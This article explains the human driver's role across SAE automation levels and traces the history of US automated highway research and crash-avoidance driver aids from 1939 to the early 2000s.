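# The human driver's role in automated vehicles: driver assistance versus full automation

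## The roles a person can have in an automated vehicle

Driving automation uses sensors, computers and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Some systems hold the car's speed or keep it in its lane while a driver watches. Others drive unsupervised on certain roads, and some taxis run with nobody at the wheel. The usual scale for sorting these features, Levels 0 to 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known to engineers as J3016. Its publisher, SAE International, is an association of engineers that writes voluntary technical standards.

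An example shows how the levels differ. A car has broken down at night and stands unlit in a motorway lane. Another car approaches from behind at 110 km/h, with a driving feature switched on and working in the conditions its maker intended.

| Level | What the feature does | Who must notice the stopped car and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous, though the car may warn or brake briefly in an emergency | The driver |
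| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 (supervised automation) | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Does all the driving in set conditions | The system, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and deals with its own failures | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | The system |

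A Level 2 car may well brake for an obstacle by itself, but it is designed to rely on the driver to detect obstacles because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some of the things it encounters. At Level 3, the system is responsible for both detecting obstacles and braking for them, and the person has no part in this unless the system fails or reaches its limits.

Rough arithmetic shows why the duty has to pass completely. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres a second, and under firm braking (7 metres per second squared) it needs about 67 metres to stop. If the headlights reveal the unlit car at 120 metres, the driver has 53 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to see it, realise it is stopped and start braking. Someone who needed five seconds to look up and take the wheel would have to be alerted 220 metres away. A request for help would come too late unless the sensors could identify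 the stopped car from at least that far.

### What a level describes

The previous edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the terms behind the table in detail. The *dynamic driving task* is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or route. Any Level 3, 4 or 5 system is called an *automated driving system* and performs the whole task while engaged.

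The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. One Level 3 feature might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather. It should not engage at 110 km/h, so the person would have to drive as usual. Level 3 and 4 features enforce these limits themselves, but Level 1 and 2 features don't have to, so the driver must judge when to use them.

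*Fallback* is the response when a system fails or leaves its operational design domain. At Level 3, a person responds, either by driving on or by stopping the vehicle safely. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to respond alone. Stopping puts the vehicle in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to stop in its current path of travel as well as on the hard shoulder. An automated vehicle that has carried out its fallback correctly could therefore be stopped in a motorway lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the condition ambiguous and described the levels of automation as widely "(mis)cited".

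SAE International describes the levels as names for different divisions of work, not as a ranking by merit or sophistication, though they are commonly misread as grades. An airport shuttle on a fenced track can be Level 4 and technically much simpler than a Level 3 car that handles rain and mixed traffic. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can determine the level from outside. A fallback user who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its fallback user, and a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The 2026 edition of the taxonomy reworded the short descriptions of the levels to make the differences clearer, but it is still "not a safety standard".

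The SAE scale has no steps between its levels. The head of the J3016 committee told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". Chinese companies have nonetheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. A car advertised this way is a Level 2 car on the SAE scale, and its driver has to watch the road.

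A level also describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one person can change roles several times in a journey. *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, a paper by Shladover and Bishop for a 2015 symposium of European and American officials and researchers, describes a hypothetical trip that begins at Level 2 on city streets and moves to Level 3 on the motorway. The vehicle returns to Level 2 for each lane change because the driver has to supervise the manoeuvre.

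### Five roles

The first role is that of a driver helped by warnings, who does all the driving while crash avoidance systems sound an alarm or brake briefly in an emergency. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) collects the views of twelve researchers, one of whom, Neville Stanton, calls this "background automation". The driver must notice everything that matters on the road and, in the example, has 1.7 seconds to act. An alarm may help, but the driver cannot wait for one. Because the help is momentary, SAE International leaves it outside Levels 1 to 5, and the driver is normally responsible for a crash, as in any other car.

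A supervisor uses a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. J3016 simply calls this person a driver, but the work is different. The supervisor must watch both the road and how the feature is handling it, and must correct the feature at once, with no promise of a warning. This can be harder than driving without the feature, because someone who waits to see whether the car will brake for the obstacle spends part of the same 1.7 seconds waiting. The role is now very common. In July 2026 China's industry ministry put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The supervisor is normally responsible too. City News Service noted that carmakers have often escaped blame after crashes by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver had not paid attention.

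The fallback user of a Level 3 system may look away from the road and do something else, but must notice a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to resume driving, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls this being receptive, as distinct from monitoring, and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without listening for it all day. The system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, and Shladover and Bishop likewise wrote of a few seconds' notice. In that time the person has to look up, work out what is happening and choose between driving on and stopping. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane, but J3016 does not require it to.

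Legal responsibility for a crash is less settled for the fallback user at Level 3 than for people in the other roles in the car. J3016 assigns technical duties but not legal ones. Under Chinese rules that take effect in July 2027, carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. Regulations can also narrow the role. SAE International allows a fallback user to be outside the vehicle, but a draft regulation from California's Department of Motor Vehicles defined the fallback user as a person physically in the driver's seat.

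A passenger does not have to notice or do anything, even when sitting behind the wheel of a Level 4 car on a motorway. The car may prompt the passenger to resume driving when the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on a response. If the passenger is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. Because there is no driver to blame, responsibility shifts towards the company that built the system or runs the service. California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed in September 2026, places its duties on the manufacturers that hold permits to operate driverless vehicles, as Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explained.

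The fifth person is a remote helper, who advises a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. The helper looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle has already braked and continues to do all the driving, so the helper has as long to respond as the vehicle can safely wait. In the motorway case, the vehicle would have to stop or steer clear by itself, and the helper might then suggest a path around the obstruction. However, a vehicle waiting in a live lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

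Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle steers or brakes in real time. A remote driver has to react as quickly as any other driver but depends on cameras and a radio link to see the road. The California law includes rules on where remote drivers work and what licences they hold, most of which take effect in July 2028. AVSC (2026), a consortium of vehicle and technology companies, published voluntary recommendations on the training, assessment, screens and well-being of remote helpers. The operating company would normally be responsible for a remote helper's mistake, much as an employer is for its staff's mistakes, though the law in this area is new.

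### Two assumptions about the driver

Two assumptions about people recur in the history of these roles. The first is that the driver is the limiting factor. People tire, look away and react slowly, and they need space between cars to make up for it. On this view, removing the driver improves safety or road capacity. A lane in which a car passes every two seconds carries 1,800 cars an hour, and halving the interval doubles the flow.

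The second assumption is that the driver is the fallback, so the machine may be imperfect because a person will catch what it misses. In interviews that Kyriakidis and colleagues published, Stanton observed that designers still treat the driver as "the last line of defence". Shladover and Bishop made a reasonable case for this approach. They argued that where safety is the main goal, a system should combine the driver's vigilance with its own, because each covers situations the other handles badly. This would hold at least until engineers can show that the machine is safer alone. Removing the driver also makes the engineering much harder, since the system loses its backup. Law often rests on the same assumption. According to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the US Department of Transportation acknowledged in a September 2026 strategy that many federal vehicle standards assume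 a human driver.

A single policy can treat the human driver as both a benchmark for the machine and its backup, as China's new standard for Levels 3 and 4 does. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and attentive human driver, Global Times reported. At Level 3, the standard also relies on a driver who is ready to take over when the system reaches its limits.

People might be poor at paying attention for hours and still be good at handling the occasional scene that a computer can't interpret. But adding a Level 2 system improves on the driver alone only if the driver catches enough of the system's misses, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a driver alone fails to respond to one stopped car in 1,000, and that the system alone fails to respond to one in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss only one in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement on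 the driver. Now suppose that the system works so smoothly that the driver stops paying close attention and misses half of the cars that the system misses. Together they miss one in 200, five times the rate of the driver alone. With these figures, the combination is safer than the driver alone only if the driver catches more than nine in ten of the system's misses. Experiments and crash data are needed to show whether real drivers stay that attentive, and a better system may make it harder for them to do so.

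The two assumptions also conflict over road capacity. Thierry Bellet, another researcher in Kyriakidis and colleagues, drew this point from the American automated highway programme of the 1990s. If the person must be able to take back control in a critical situation, cars need larger gaps and lower speeds so that the person has time to understand the scene. Roads could then carry less traffic with automated cars than with ordinary ones. Bellet thought this could be avoided only if society accepted that the automation, not the driver, was responsible when an automated car crashed.

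## Automated highways: removing the driver to gain road capacity, 1939 to 1997

An automated highway is a road, or a set of lanes on one, where computers do all the driving. The driver drives the car onto it and takes over again at the exit. Engineers worked on this idea long before computers could drive on ordinary streets, because motorways are simpler to drive on and some of the equipment can be built into the road.

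General Motors exhibited "driverless" cars at the New York World's Fair in 1939, and in the 1950s its engineers tested cars with radio-controlled steering and speed. The attraction then was comfort, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an outside assessment of the later federal programme. General Motors pictured drivers reading the newspaper over coffee while their cars drove along the new Interstate highways, and did not yet stress safety or capacity. In the 1960s, as freeways filled up, researchers increasingly saw automation as a way to fit more cars on them. In the late 1970s, General Motors used federal funding, which ended in 1980, to look for a single best design that the country could build before 2000.

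In 1991 Congress revived the effort to automate highways with the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a law funding roads and public transport. The Act directed the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, and set 1997 as the target for opening the first fully automated road or test track. The equipment had to fit both new and existing cars, and the research had to cover human factors, meaning how people behave with the automated system and what they can do.

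The Department of Transportation took this as a call for a public demonstration and added the larger aim of choosing one design for the whole country and testing a prototype by 2002. It gave the job to the National Automated Highway System Consortium, which began work in October 1994. General Motors led the nine core members. The others were Delco Electronics, Hughes Electronics, Lockheed Martin, the engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, Carnegie Mellon University, the California Department of Transportation and PATH, a research programme at the University of California. The budget was $202 million over seven years, with the government paying up to 80 per cent, according to *Surface Transportation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

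### The driver as the limit on a lane

Rodney Slater, head of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), announced the programme in October 1993. In a speech that the Transportation Research Board reprinted, he said the gains from other new road technology would be "limited by the abilities of the person in the driver's seat". In *The United States Department of Transportation Status Report on the Automated Highway*, Lay, McHale and Stevens (1996) blamed drivers' slow reactions, poor eyesight, inattention and fatigue for most crashes and for the limit on the number of cars a lane can carry.

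An illustrative calculation shows how the ceiling arises. The hourly flow in a lane is the speed of the cars divided by the length of road that each one takes up, including the gap in front of it:

cars per hour = 3,600 × speed ÷ (car length + gap)

If 5-metre cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and drivers leave a gap of 1.5 seconds, mostly to allow for their own reaction time, each car takes up 50 metres of lane, 45 of them empty. The lane then carries 2,160 cars an hour. Driving faster hardly helps, because the gap grows with speed. At 40 metres a second the flow is about 2,215, less than 3 per cent more. Lay and colleagues put the best flow achieved on real freeways at a similar 2,200.

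Computers could instead drive the cars in platoons, lines of cars that travel close together and brake in unison. Ten cars with 2-metre gaps between them form a platoon 68 metres long. With 60 metres of clear road between platoons, ten cars occupy 128 metres, and the lane carries about 8,440 cars an hour, nearly four times as many as before.

A computer can hold such a short gap because it receives data about the car in front very quickly. In the system described in California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, radar measured the distance to the car ahead, and a radio link gave each car the speed and acceleration of the car ahead and the platoon's leader 50 times a second. A following car could therefore begin to brake almost as soon as the leader did.

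PATH's engineers also argued that short gaps make crashes milder, since two cars that start at the same speed have little room to develop a difference before they touch. If the car in front brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the one behind fails to brake, the rear car hits at a relative speed of about 19 km/h from 2 metres back and about 90 km/h from 45 metres back. These figures cover only the first impact and ignore the rest of the platoon arriving behind. The Transportation Research Board reported that, in the consortium's own computer models, automated cars travelling singly collided less often than cars in platoons at most levels of traffic, but platoons had fewer high-speed collisions. Taking both frequency and speed into account, platoons were safest in the models above 3,500 cars per lane per hour.

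Both Lay and colleagues and GAO reported that the Department estimated a doubling or tripling of capacity, less than a fourfold gain. The simple formula omits the spare room that vehicles need to join a lane, leave it or change places. California PATH cut its own figure by a quarter to allow for entries and exits, which reduced the gain to about double. The same deduction from the illustrative 8,440 leaves about 6,330, slightly less than three times the flow with human drivers.

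| Estimate | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Illustration: human drivers, 1.5-second gaps | 2,160 |
| Illustration: platoons of ten, 2-metre gaps | 8,440 |
| California PATH: human drivers at 65 mph | 2,000 |
| California PATH: platoons of eight, 6.5-metre gaps | 5,700, or 4,300 after allowing for entries and exits |
| Consortium models: human drivers | 2,200 |
| Consortium models: automated cars driving singly in their own lanes | 1,500 to 5,000 |
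| Consortium models: platoons in their own lanes | 2,300 to 11,000 |

The consortium's estimates varied widely with the assumptions. Its lowest estimate for single cars had automation carrying less traffic than human drivers did. The models also left out lorries and had no ramps between the start and end of the road, so even these figures are for easier conditions than those on a real road.

### Europe and Japan kept the driver

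European carmakers had begun a programme called PROMETHEUS in the late 1980s. Its full name included the phrase "highest efficiency and unprecedented safety", and its goals were much like the American ones, but in much of its work a person would still be driving. Matthias Schulze of Daimler-Benz outlined the programme at a workshop in San Diego in August 1997, and his slides appear in FHWA's *Proceedings of the International AHS Workshop* (1997). He listed cooperative driving, collision avoidance and cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. He also defined vehicle automation broadly enough to include helping a driver in an emergency.

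One of the projects that followed, CHAUFFEUR, combined the two approaches. It linked two lorries with an electronic "tow-bar", so that a person drove the first and the second followed by itself. In longer convoys, the lorries behind might have no driver at all, since they only had to follow while the lead driver dealt with the unpredictable road ahead.

The Dutch transport ministry belonged to the American programme but planned to introduce automation in steps, beginning with adaptive cruise control. One of its officials, Job Klijnhout, told the workshop that people had little trust in fully automated highways. He also warned that drivers with adaptive cruise control but no automatic emergency brake reacted late.

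Japan also planned in stages. According to FHWA, its researchers presented a programme at the same workshop called AHS-i, c, a, for information, control and automation. Equipment on the road would first inform the driver, then help to control the car and finally do the driving. The American plan, by contrast, was to specify the final system first.

With a staged approach, each improvement could be useful on its own, but cars could not travel in tightly packed platoons until nobody in them had to be ready to take control.

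### Three ways to divide the work between car and road

The consortium's designs differed mainly in how much they relied on the road, and the Transportation Research Board grouped them into three concepts. In the first, each car drove itself with its own sensors and computers, often in ordinary traffic. States would not have to build anything, but motorists would have to buy more expensive cars. An automated car could not coordinate with the human drivers around it, so it could not follow them closely, and the lane would gain little capacity.

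In the second concept, automated cars also shared information by radio so they could coordinate lane changes, send hazard warnings and drive close together. They could use ordinary lanes or dedicated ones, but large gains in capacity were likely only in lanes closed to human drivers.

The third concept put automated cars on separate lanes behind fences or barriers, which would also keep out animals and debris. Equipment in or beside the road would help steer the cars and manage the traffic. Platoons could run fast and close together, and the cars might be cheaper because they would rely partly on the road equipment. But the state would have to pay for the road, and either build new lanes or take them from existing traffic.

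The case for removing the driver depended on whether automated cars would share lanes with human drivers or have their own. Sharing lanes would cost the public little but add little capacity. Dedicated lanes would add much more, but someone would have to provide them.

### Getting on and off

People would still drive their cars to and from an automated highway. Before the consortium started, the Department paid 15 teams of researchers to look for obstacles to the idea, and they reported many problems with entering and leaving the road. The system would have to check that each car was fit to enter, perhaps while it was moving, and cars might have to queue at the entrance. Many freeway trips are short, so a slow entrance could use up the time saved in the automated lane. GAO added that built-up areas might not have the extra space needed to form platoons and inspect cars.

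Leaving the automated highway was harder, because the system had to return control to someone who might have been doing something else for an hour. According to the Transportation Research Board, the teams concluded that the system should test whether the driver was ready, and should make the driver actively take control instead of simply handing it over. A car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 300 metres during a ten-second test. The road would also need a safe place for the cars of drivers who failed the test or slept through it.

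Congestion at exits could also undo much of the benefit. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a quarter of the cars in a lane want the same exit. With human drivers and a flow of 2,000 cars an hour, 500 leave each hour. If automation raises the flow to 6,000, 1,500 leave and meet the same traffic lights at the bottom of the ramp. If the street can accept only 1,000 an hour, the queue grows by 500 cars every hour and eventually reaches the automated lane. GAO reported the same concern about exit ramps and the streets they feed, and expected opposition from people living nearby.

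The designs did not fully dispense with the driver between entrance and exit. Some of the early research teams warned against letting drivers relax completely, because a system that could make up for total inattention would be expensive. General Motors, by contrast, had depicted a driver with a newspaper and coffee. Keeping the driver attentive also weakened the argument about capacity, which depended on not having to wait for a person to react.

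Congress had asked for research on this relationship between people and machines, and the Department paid the engineering company Honeywell for a three-year study. Honeywell did most of the work before the consortium began. The consortium then changed the designs under consideration, which made Honeywell's results hard to use, and did little human factors research itself. The Transportation Research Board identified this as a gap that an outside reviewer might have caught earlier.

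### What the 1997 demonstration tested

The consortium met Congress's deadline in August 1997 with several days of public rides on Interstate 15 near San Diego. It used 12 kilometres of car-pool lanes separated from the main carriageways by concrete barriers. FHWA counted seven demonstrations and 26 vehicles, including cars, buses and lorries.

California PATH used a platoon of eight Buick LeSabres to make the case that automation could increase road capacity. The cars followed one another 6.5 metres apart at speeds up to the highway limit, guided by magnets buried in the road about every 1.2 metres. PATH reported that they held the gap to within 10 centimetres while cruising. One car could leave the line, change lanes, travel by itself for a mile and rejoin at the back. The platoon ran for several weeks and carried more than a thousand visitors, according to *Design and Experimental Implementation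 of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon of Automated Vehicles*.

Other teams' demonstrations relied on the road to different degrees. Carnegie Mellon and the Houston bus authority ran cars and buses that used their own sensors to change lanes and avoid obstacles. Ohio State University used radar-reflective tape on the road. Toyota showed how full automation might grow out of driver assistance, starting with warnings to the driver, then adding adaptive cruise control, and finishing with two cars driving themselves.

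The event was good evidence that computers could steer and space ordinary cars precisely at motorway speeds, but much weaker evidence about traffic. One platoon of eight cars cannot show that a lane will carry 4,300 cars an hour, because that depends on how hundreds of platoons form, split and make way for one another. The lanes had no ramps along the way, so all eight cars started from rest together and stopped together at the end. PATH's engineers acknowledged that a working highway would need functions they had not included. Government Technology reported that the road was closed to midday traffic. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* lists mixed automated and manual driving among the functions shown, but this was a staged display with prepared vehicles, which is very different from rush-hour traffic on a public road.

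The people in the cars were mostly passengers on a short ride, so the event revealed little about how ordinary motorists would resume driving after a long one. A photograph in PATH's own account shows one of its engineers reading a newspaper at nearly 40 mph, but the driver was still part of the safety plan. The PATH software could handle many faults, for example by widening the gaps if the radio failed, but it prompted the driver to intervene if the steering, throttle or brake mechanism failed. At a gap of 6.5 metres, a car that had lost its brakes would reach the one in front in about 1.4 seconds if that car braked firmly.

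### The 1998 review

By the time of the demonstration, the Department was already turning away from a fully automated highway. It had asked the Transportation Research Board to review the programme, and a committee of 15 people from industry, government and universities held its first meeting in San Diego during the event. The committee concluded that nobody was likely to settle on a national design within seven years, and that the attempt should stop. It still called the consortium "bold and innovative", and recommended further research on communication between vehicles and with the road.

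Much of the Transportation Research Board's criticism concerned how the Department had set up the work. The consortium had to judge whether automated highways were a good idea and also persuade the public and the industry to want them. The committee thought that promoting automated highways had distorted the consortium's evaluation of them. For instance, after a two-day meeting of land use experts, the consortium announced that the experts expected automated highways to have little effect on how cities grew, but the committee found no such conclusion in the meeting's draft report.

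The same conflict affected the most important design decision, which was whether automated cars would share lanes with human drivers. The consortium's models showed little gain in safety or capacity from shared lanes, which favored separate ones, but many state transport officials doubted that they could pay for separate lanes or defend them politically. Because the consortium also had a duty to build support, it hesitated to drop the shared-lane design despite its own results.

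Officials had reason to be wary of separate lanes. If a state reserved one lane in four for automated cars when only one car in fifty had the equipment, the other 98 per cent of cars would have to share three lanes. If the state waited until more people owned automated cars, buyers would have little reason to pay for equipment they couldn't yet use. GAO also reported objections that separate lanes would be unfair, because the public would be paying for lanes that only wealthier drivers could afford to use.

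Liability was a problem for the companies and the states. After an ordinary crash, motorists or their insurers usually sue one another, since drivers cause most crashes. If computers were driving, victims would be more likely to blame the carmaker or the highway department, and a single failure in a platoon might injure many people. GAO noted that carmakers and highway departments might hold back unless the law limited their liability. The consortium expected courts and legislatures to handle liability much as they had for conventional cars and roads. The Transportation Research Board's committee found that view "especially optimistic and highly conjectural", since it rested on workshop discussions.

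The safety argument had a different weakness, because planners wanted automated lanes where congestion was worst, mainly on urban freeways, which were already relatively safe. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15 per cent of the country's motor traffic but had only 5 per cent of its fatal crashes, making them about a third as deadly per mile driven as the average American road. Lay and colleagues cited an estimate that automation could improve safety by up to 80 per cent on the roads that had it. An 80 per cent cut in fatal crashes on every urban Interstate would reduce the national total by about 4 per cent, and perfect automation there would reduce it by 5 per cent. The committee acknowledged that the benefit could be larger if the new lanes drew traffic away from more dangerous roads, but the roads that most needed safer driving were mostly rural and poor candidates for special lanes.

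Supporters of the programme could reply that the committee had offered no other way to gain so much capacity. American traffic had grown almost fivefold since 1950, and more than 45 per cent of urban Interstates were already carrying more traffic than their design capacity. Widening them was expensive and often unpopular. The consortium estimated that an automated lane in a city would cost about as much as a car-pool lane, and that a state would need only half as many lanes if each carried twice the traffic. It also estimated that platoons could cut fuel use by up to 25 per cent per vehicle mile, because cars that follow closely meet less air resistance. (It did not report what would happen to total fuel use if easier travel encouraged people to drive more.)

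Lay and colleagues also answered the complaint that the programme mixed too many interests. Neither carmakers nor states had a reason to build their part of an automated highway system before the other part existed, so somebody had to bring them together. The Department thought that only the federal government could support research whose benefits were so distant. In the consortium's defence, federal funding also fell short in two of its first three years, and preparing the demonstration that Congress required took staff and money away from the research.

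These are good reasons to study automated highways, but weaker ones for choosing a national design by a fixed date. The committee agreed that the need for capacity was real. It did not examine the technology in detail, and its members disagreed about whether full automation would eventually work. It argued that technical work could not settle who should pay, who should be liable and who should give up a lane, and that the consortium had made little progress on those questions.

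Before the review came out, the Department had already decided, for financial and political reasons, to stop funding the consortium. Officials told GAO that the administration had almost no interest in research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce benefits, and that states and local planners had shown limited interest. In December 1997 the Department told the consortium that all funding would end the following September. It moved its support to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, a programme to help drivers avoid crashes. The director of the office in charge had insisted to GAO that the Department was not abandoning full automation and that the new driver aids would be "stepping stones" towards it.

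## The return to helping the driver, 1997 to 2012, and what crash avoidance achieved

The Intelligent Vehicle Initiative began in 1997. It kept much of the automated highway programme's technology but left people driving.

### Why the Department changed course

The Department began to rethink its priorities in late 1996, months before the San Diego demonstration. It wanted safety equipment in cars sooner, and a shortage of research funds hastened the decision. According to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), the shortage arose when the 1991 Act expired in late 1997 and Congress extended it only temporarily.

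Crash avoidance seemed likely to produce results sooner. Officials told GAO that they expected to have prototype vehicles with several such systems in six to eight years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, estimated that driver aids could eliminate about 1 million of the country's 6.4 million crashes a year. It had already done much of the research on warnings, but one of its senior officials said it was still important to find out whether drivers could take in the extra information without driving less safely.

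The change left nobody clearly responsible for road capacity. ITS America, a transport technology association, held a forum on the plan in August 1997, recorded in its *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative Forum Proceedings* (1997). Hamed Benouar of the California Department of Transportation could not see how the initiative would address congestion in the long term. Steven Shladover of California PATH wanted it to build on full automation as well as on warnings and assistance. He also warned that it might look like corporate welfare unless it paid for work that companies would not otherwise do. Eugene Farber of Ford wanted projects that would bring benefits within ten years. One suggestion from the discussion groups was that the government should avoid any mention of automated highways.

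The Transportation Research Board's committee accepted the new emphasis on safety but thought research on capacity should continue alongside it. GAO had a similar worry, because the automated highway programme had been the Department's main long-term research on transport technology.

### The human-centered driver

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative Business Plan* (1997) attributed about 90 per cent of police-reported crashes primarily to driver error. But it also stressed the "significant and continuing role of the driver" and praised people's eyesight and ability to judge risk. It noted that in a century of motoring, no car technology had tried to do what drivers do with their eyes when they decide how fast to go and where to steer.

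These two views of the driver are consistent if most errors are brief lapses by people who otherwise drive well. A machine that helps such a driver may only need to provide a little more time to react, whereas one that replaces the driver has to match everything the driver can do. In *The Intelligent Vehicle Initiative*, an article from the Department's research centre, Cheryl Little cited an estimate that an extra half-second to react would prevent 60 per cent of crashes at intersections and about 30 per cent of head-on crashes.

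The Department called its approach "human-centered", a term it took from a White House science council that had called for such transport systems in 1996. Designers were to start from what drivers need, what they can do and where they fail. In practice this often meant making separate devices work together. Carmakers and accessory firms were adding navigation, telephones and collision warnings one at a time, so a driver might get a message about a nearby restaurant at the same moment as a warning to brake. The central system Little described would hold back the less urgent message.

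Human-centered design also meant asking how people would change their driving in response to a device. In its discussion paper for the forum, the Department warned of a "paradox" in which a safety system could make driving more dangerous if it encouraged aggression or made the task more complicated. The example was antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking but only work properly if the driver presses the pedal firmly and holds it down. Many people had learned to pump it. Little reported a survey in which 49 per cent of drivers misused antilock brakes or did not know how to use them. Early studies had found no clear reduction in crashes.

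### Three generations of vehicles

Little's forecast had three generations of intelligent vehicles over about 20 years, ending with the automated highway. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative* (2000), a revised business plan, also had three generations but a much more modest end point.

| Generation | Little's forecast, 1997 | The Department's plan, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
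| First | In 5 to 10 years: information and warnings, with limited automatic help | Ready to prepare for production by 2003: early driver assistance |
| Second | In 10 to 15 years: brief automatic control in emergencies | Ready for production planning by 2008: advanced warnings and perhaps some early collision avoidance |
| Third | In about 20 years: fully automated highways | Ready for production planning by 2012: harder problems such as crashes at intersections |

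Full automation, still the Department's long-term aim in 1997, was no longer one of the planned generations. Even automatic control in an imminent crash, such as emergency braking, was "not currently in any near-term plans", according to the 2000 plan. Mike Briggs of General Motors had been more ambitious at the 1997 forum, suggesting that the first generation of cars should include some limited intervention.

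The case for the programme rested on an estimate that NHTSA made in 1996, before there was much experience with these systems on the road. The estimate assumed that every vehicle had all three systems below.

| Type of crash | Crashes a year (millions) | Crashes the system could address (millions) | Share of those prevented | Crashes prevented (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.66 | 1.55 | 51% | 0.79 |
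| Lane change or merge | 0.24 | 0.19 | 47% | 0.09 |
| Leaving the road | 1.24 | 0.46 | 65% | 0.30 |

The total, about 1.18 million, was roughly one crash in six. The Department called the figures preliminary, but it was less careful about deaths in its publications. The forum paper claimed a 17 per cent cut in crashes in one place and a 17 per cent cut in fatalities in another. Little wrote that the three systems would save 17,500 lives a year, which is hard to believe. The Department counted about 14,600 deaths in rear-end and road-departure crashes in 1998, so preventing all of them would still have saved almost 3,000 fewer lives than Little estimated.

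By 2003, buyers could get adaptive cruise control and lane-departure warnings, and rear-end collision warnings were available for lorries, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Mineta Announces Opening*. The initiative closed in 2005, as the department's *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative Final Report* (2005) recorded. Its successors worked on combined warning systems, crashes at intersections and radio links between vehicles and the road.

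### Warning, emergency control and continuous control

The 2000 plan sorted driver aids by whether they advised the driver or controlled the car, and by whether a crash was merely possible or about to happen. For the driver's role, the important distinction is whether an aid gives a warning, intervenes briefly or controls the car for minutes or hours.

A forward collision warning uses radar or a camera to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It sounds an alarm when little time remains, and the driver must then brake or steer. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h comes up behind a queue moving at 18 km/h, so that the gap shrinks by 15 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 22.5 metres before braking begins. With firm braking (7 metres per second squared), it shrinks by about another 16 metres before the car slows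 to the queue's speed. The alarm therefore has to sound when the queue is nearly 39 metres away, about 2.6 seconds before impact.

At that point many attentive drivers are already about to brake or change lanes, so the alarm annoys them. If engineers delay the alarm, it comes too late for a driver who is looking away.

Automatic emergency braking avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to wait for the driver to react. In the same example, it could start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact, if we ignore the system's own short delay. It also adds force when the driver brakes too gently. Electronic stability control also intervenes briefly. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning, and if the car starts to skid, it brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. Neither system takes over the ordinary work of driving, and the driver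 usually has no reason to notice them.

Adaptive cruise control works continuously. The driver chooses a speed and a following distance, and the car adjusts its speed to keep them. The 1997 business plan described a version that responded to moving vehicles and slowed by coasting or changing down a gear, while only more advanced versions would detect a vehicle that had stopped. A driver using the simpler version could follow traffic for an hour without touching a pedal and then have to brake for a stationary car.

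The plan also described a system that would steer to keep the car in the centre of its lane, while the driver could take over at any time. Driving with both systems on is now called supervised automation. Little quoted Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected the driver's role to expand to include "monitor of the automation". The Department's forum paper observed that companies were developing adaptive cruise control for convenience rather than safety.

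### What happened to crashes

Stability control has some of the strongest evidence of any crash avoidance system. In *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007), Jennifer Dang of NHTSA compared vehicles that had the system with earlier versions of similar models that did not. As a control group, Dang used crashes that stability control could hardly have affected, to allow for differences in how much people drove. Cars with the system had 36 per cent fewer fatal crashes in which the vehicle ran off the road, and light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles, had 70 per cent fewer. Newer versions of a model may differ in other ways, but small design changes are unlikely to explain effects this large.

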